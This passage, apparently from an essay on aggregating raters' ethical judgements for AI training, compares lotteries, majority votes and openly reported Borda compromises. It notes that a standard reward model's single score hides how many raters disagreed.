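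A random dictatorship requires each option's share of first choices, which pooled pairwise labels can't always determine. Suppose half the raters rank three acts A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and B is nobody's first choice. The pairs also split evenly if half the raters rank the acts B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, but then A is nobody's first choice. Kim and colleagues work out which first-choice shares are compatible with the labels and choose probabilities close to them. A researcher who had kept each rater's answers together could count the first choices directly, which is a practical argument for the perspectivists' advice.

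Lotteries work better when raters disagree because they hold different standards than when they disagree because some have made errors. If each rater has a 60 per cent chance of identifying the more ethical act, a lottery based on their votes is also right about 60 per cent of the time, however many raters there are, so it loses the accuracy that a large majority vote would have under the jury theorem. A lottery also gives a 5 per cent chance to an option that 5 per cent of raters favour and everyone else finds abhorrent, unless someone has excluded it. And it treats identical cases differently, which may be acceptable when allocating a single kidney but is hard to defend in a court.

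**An open compromise.** An institution can use a full ranking and say that it is a compromise. It would state who the raters were, which rule merged their answers, and how many raters each important comparison overrules. In the 55/45 example, it could report that B comes first by Borda score although 55 per cent of raters put A above it. Readers would then know that a majority rule would rank A above B, and they could argue about the choice of rule.

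Publishing this information doesn't change who loses or justify the rule. Fleisig and colleagues suggest choosing openly between more democratic and more expert-driven methods according to the task, so that doctors might decide a medical question and all members might decide a community's norms. People can still dispute which kind of question the clinic faces. A hospital can also print the vote shares beside its policy, but a standard reward model outputs only a score, so a language model trained on that score gets no information that 55 per cent of raters disagreed.
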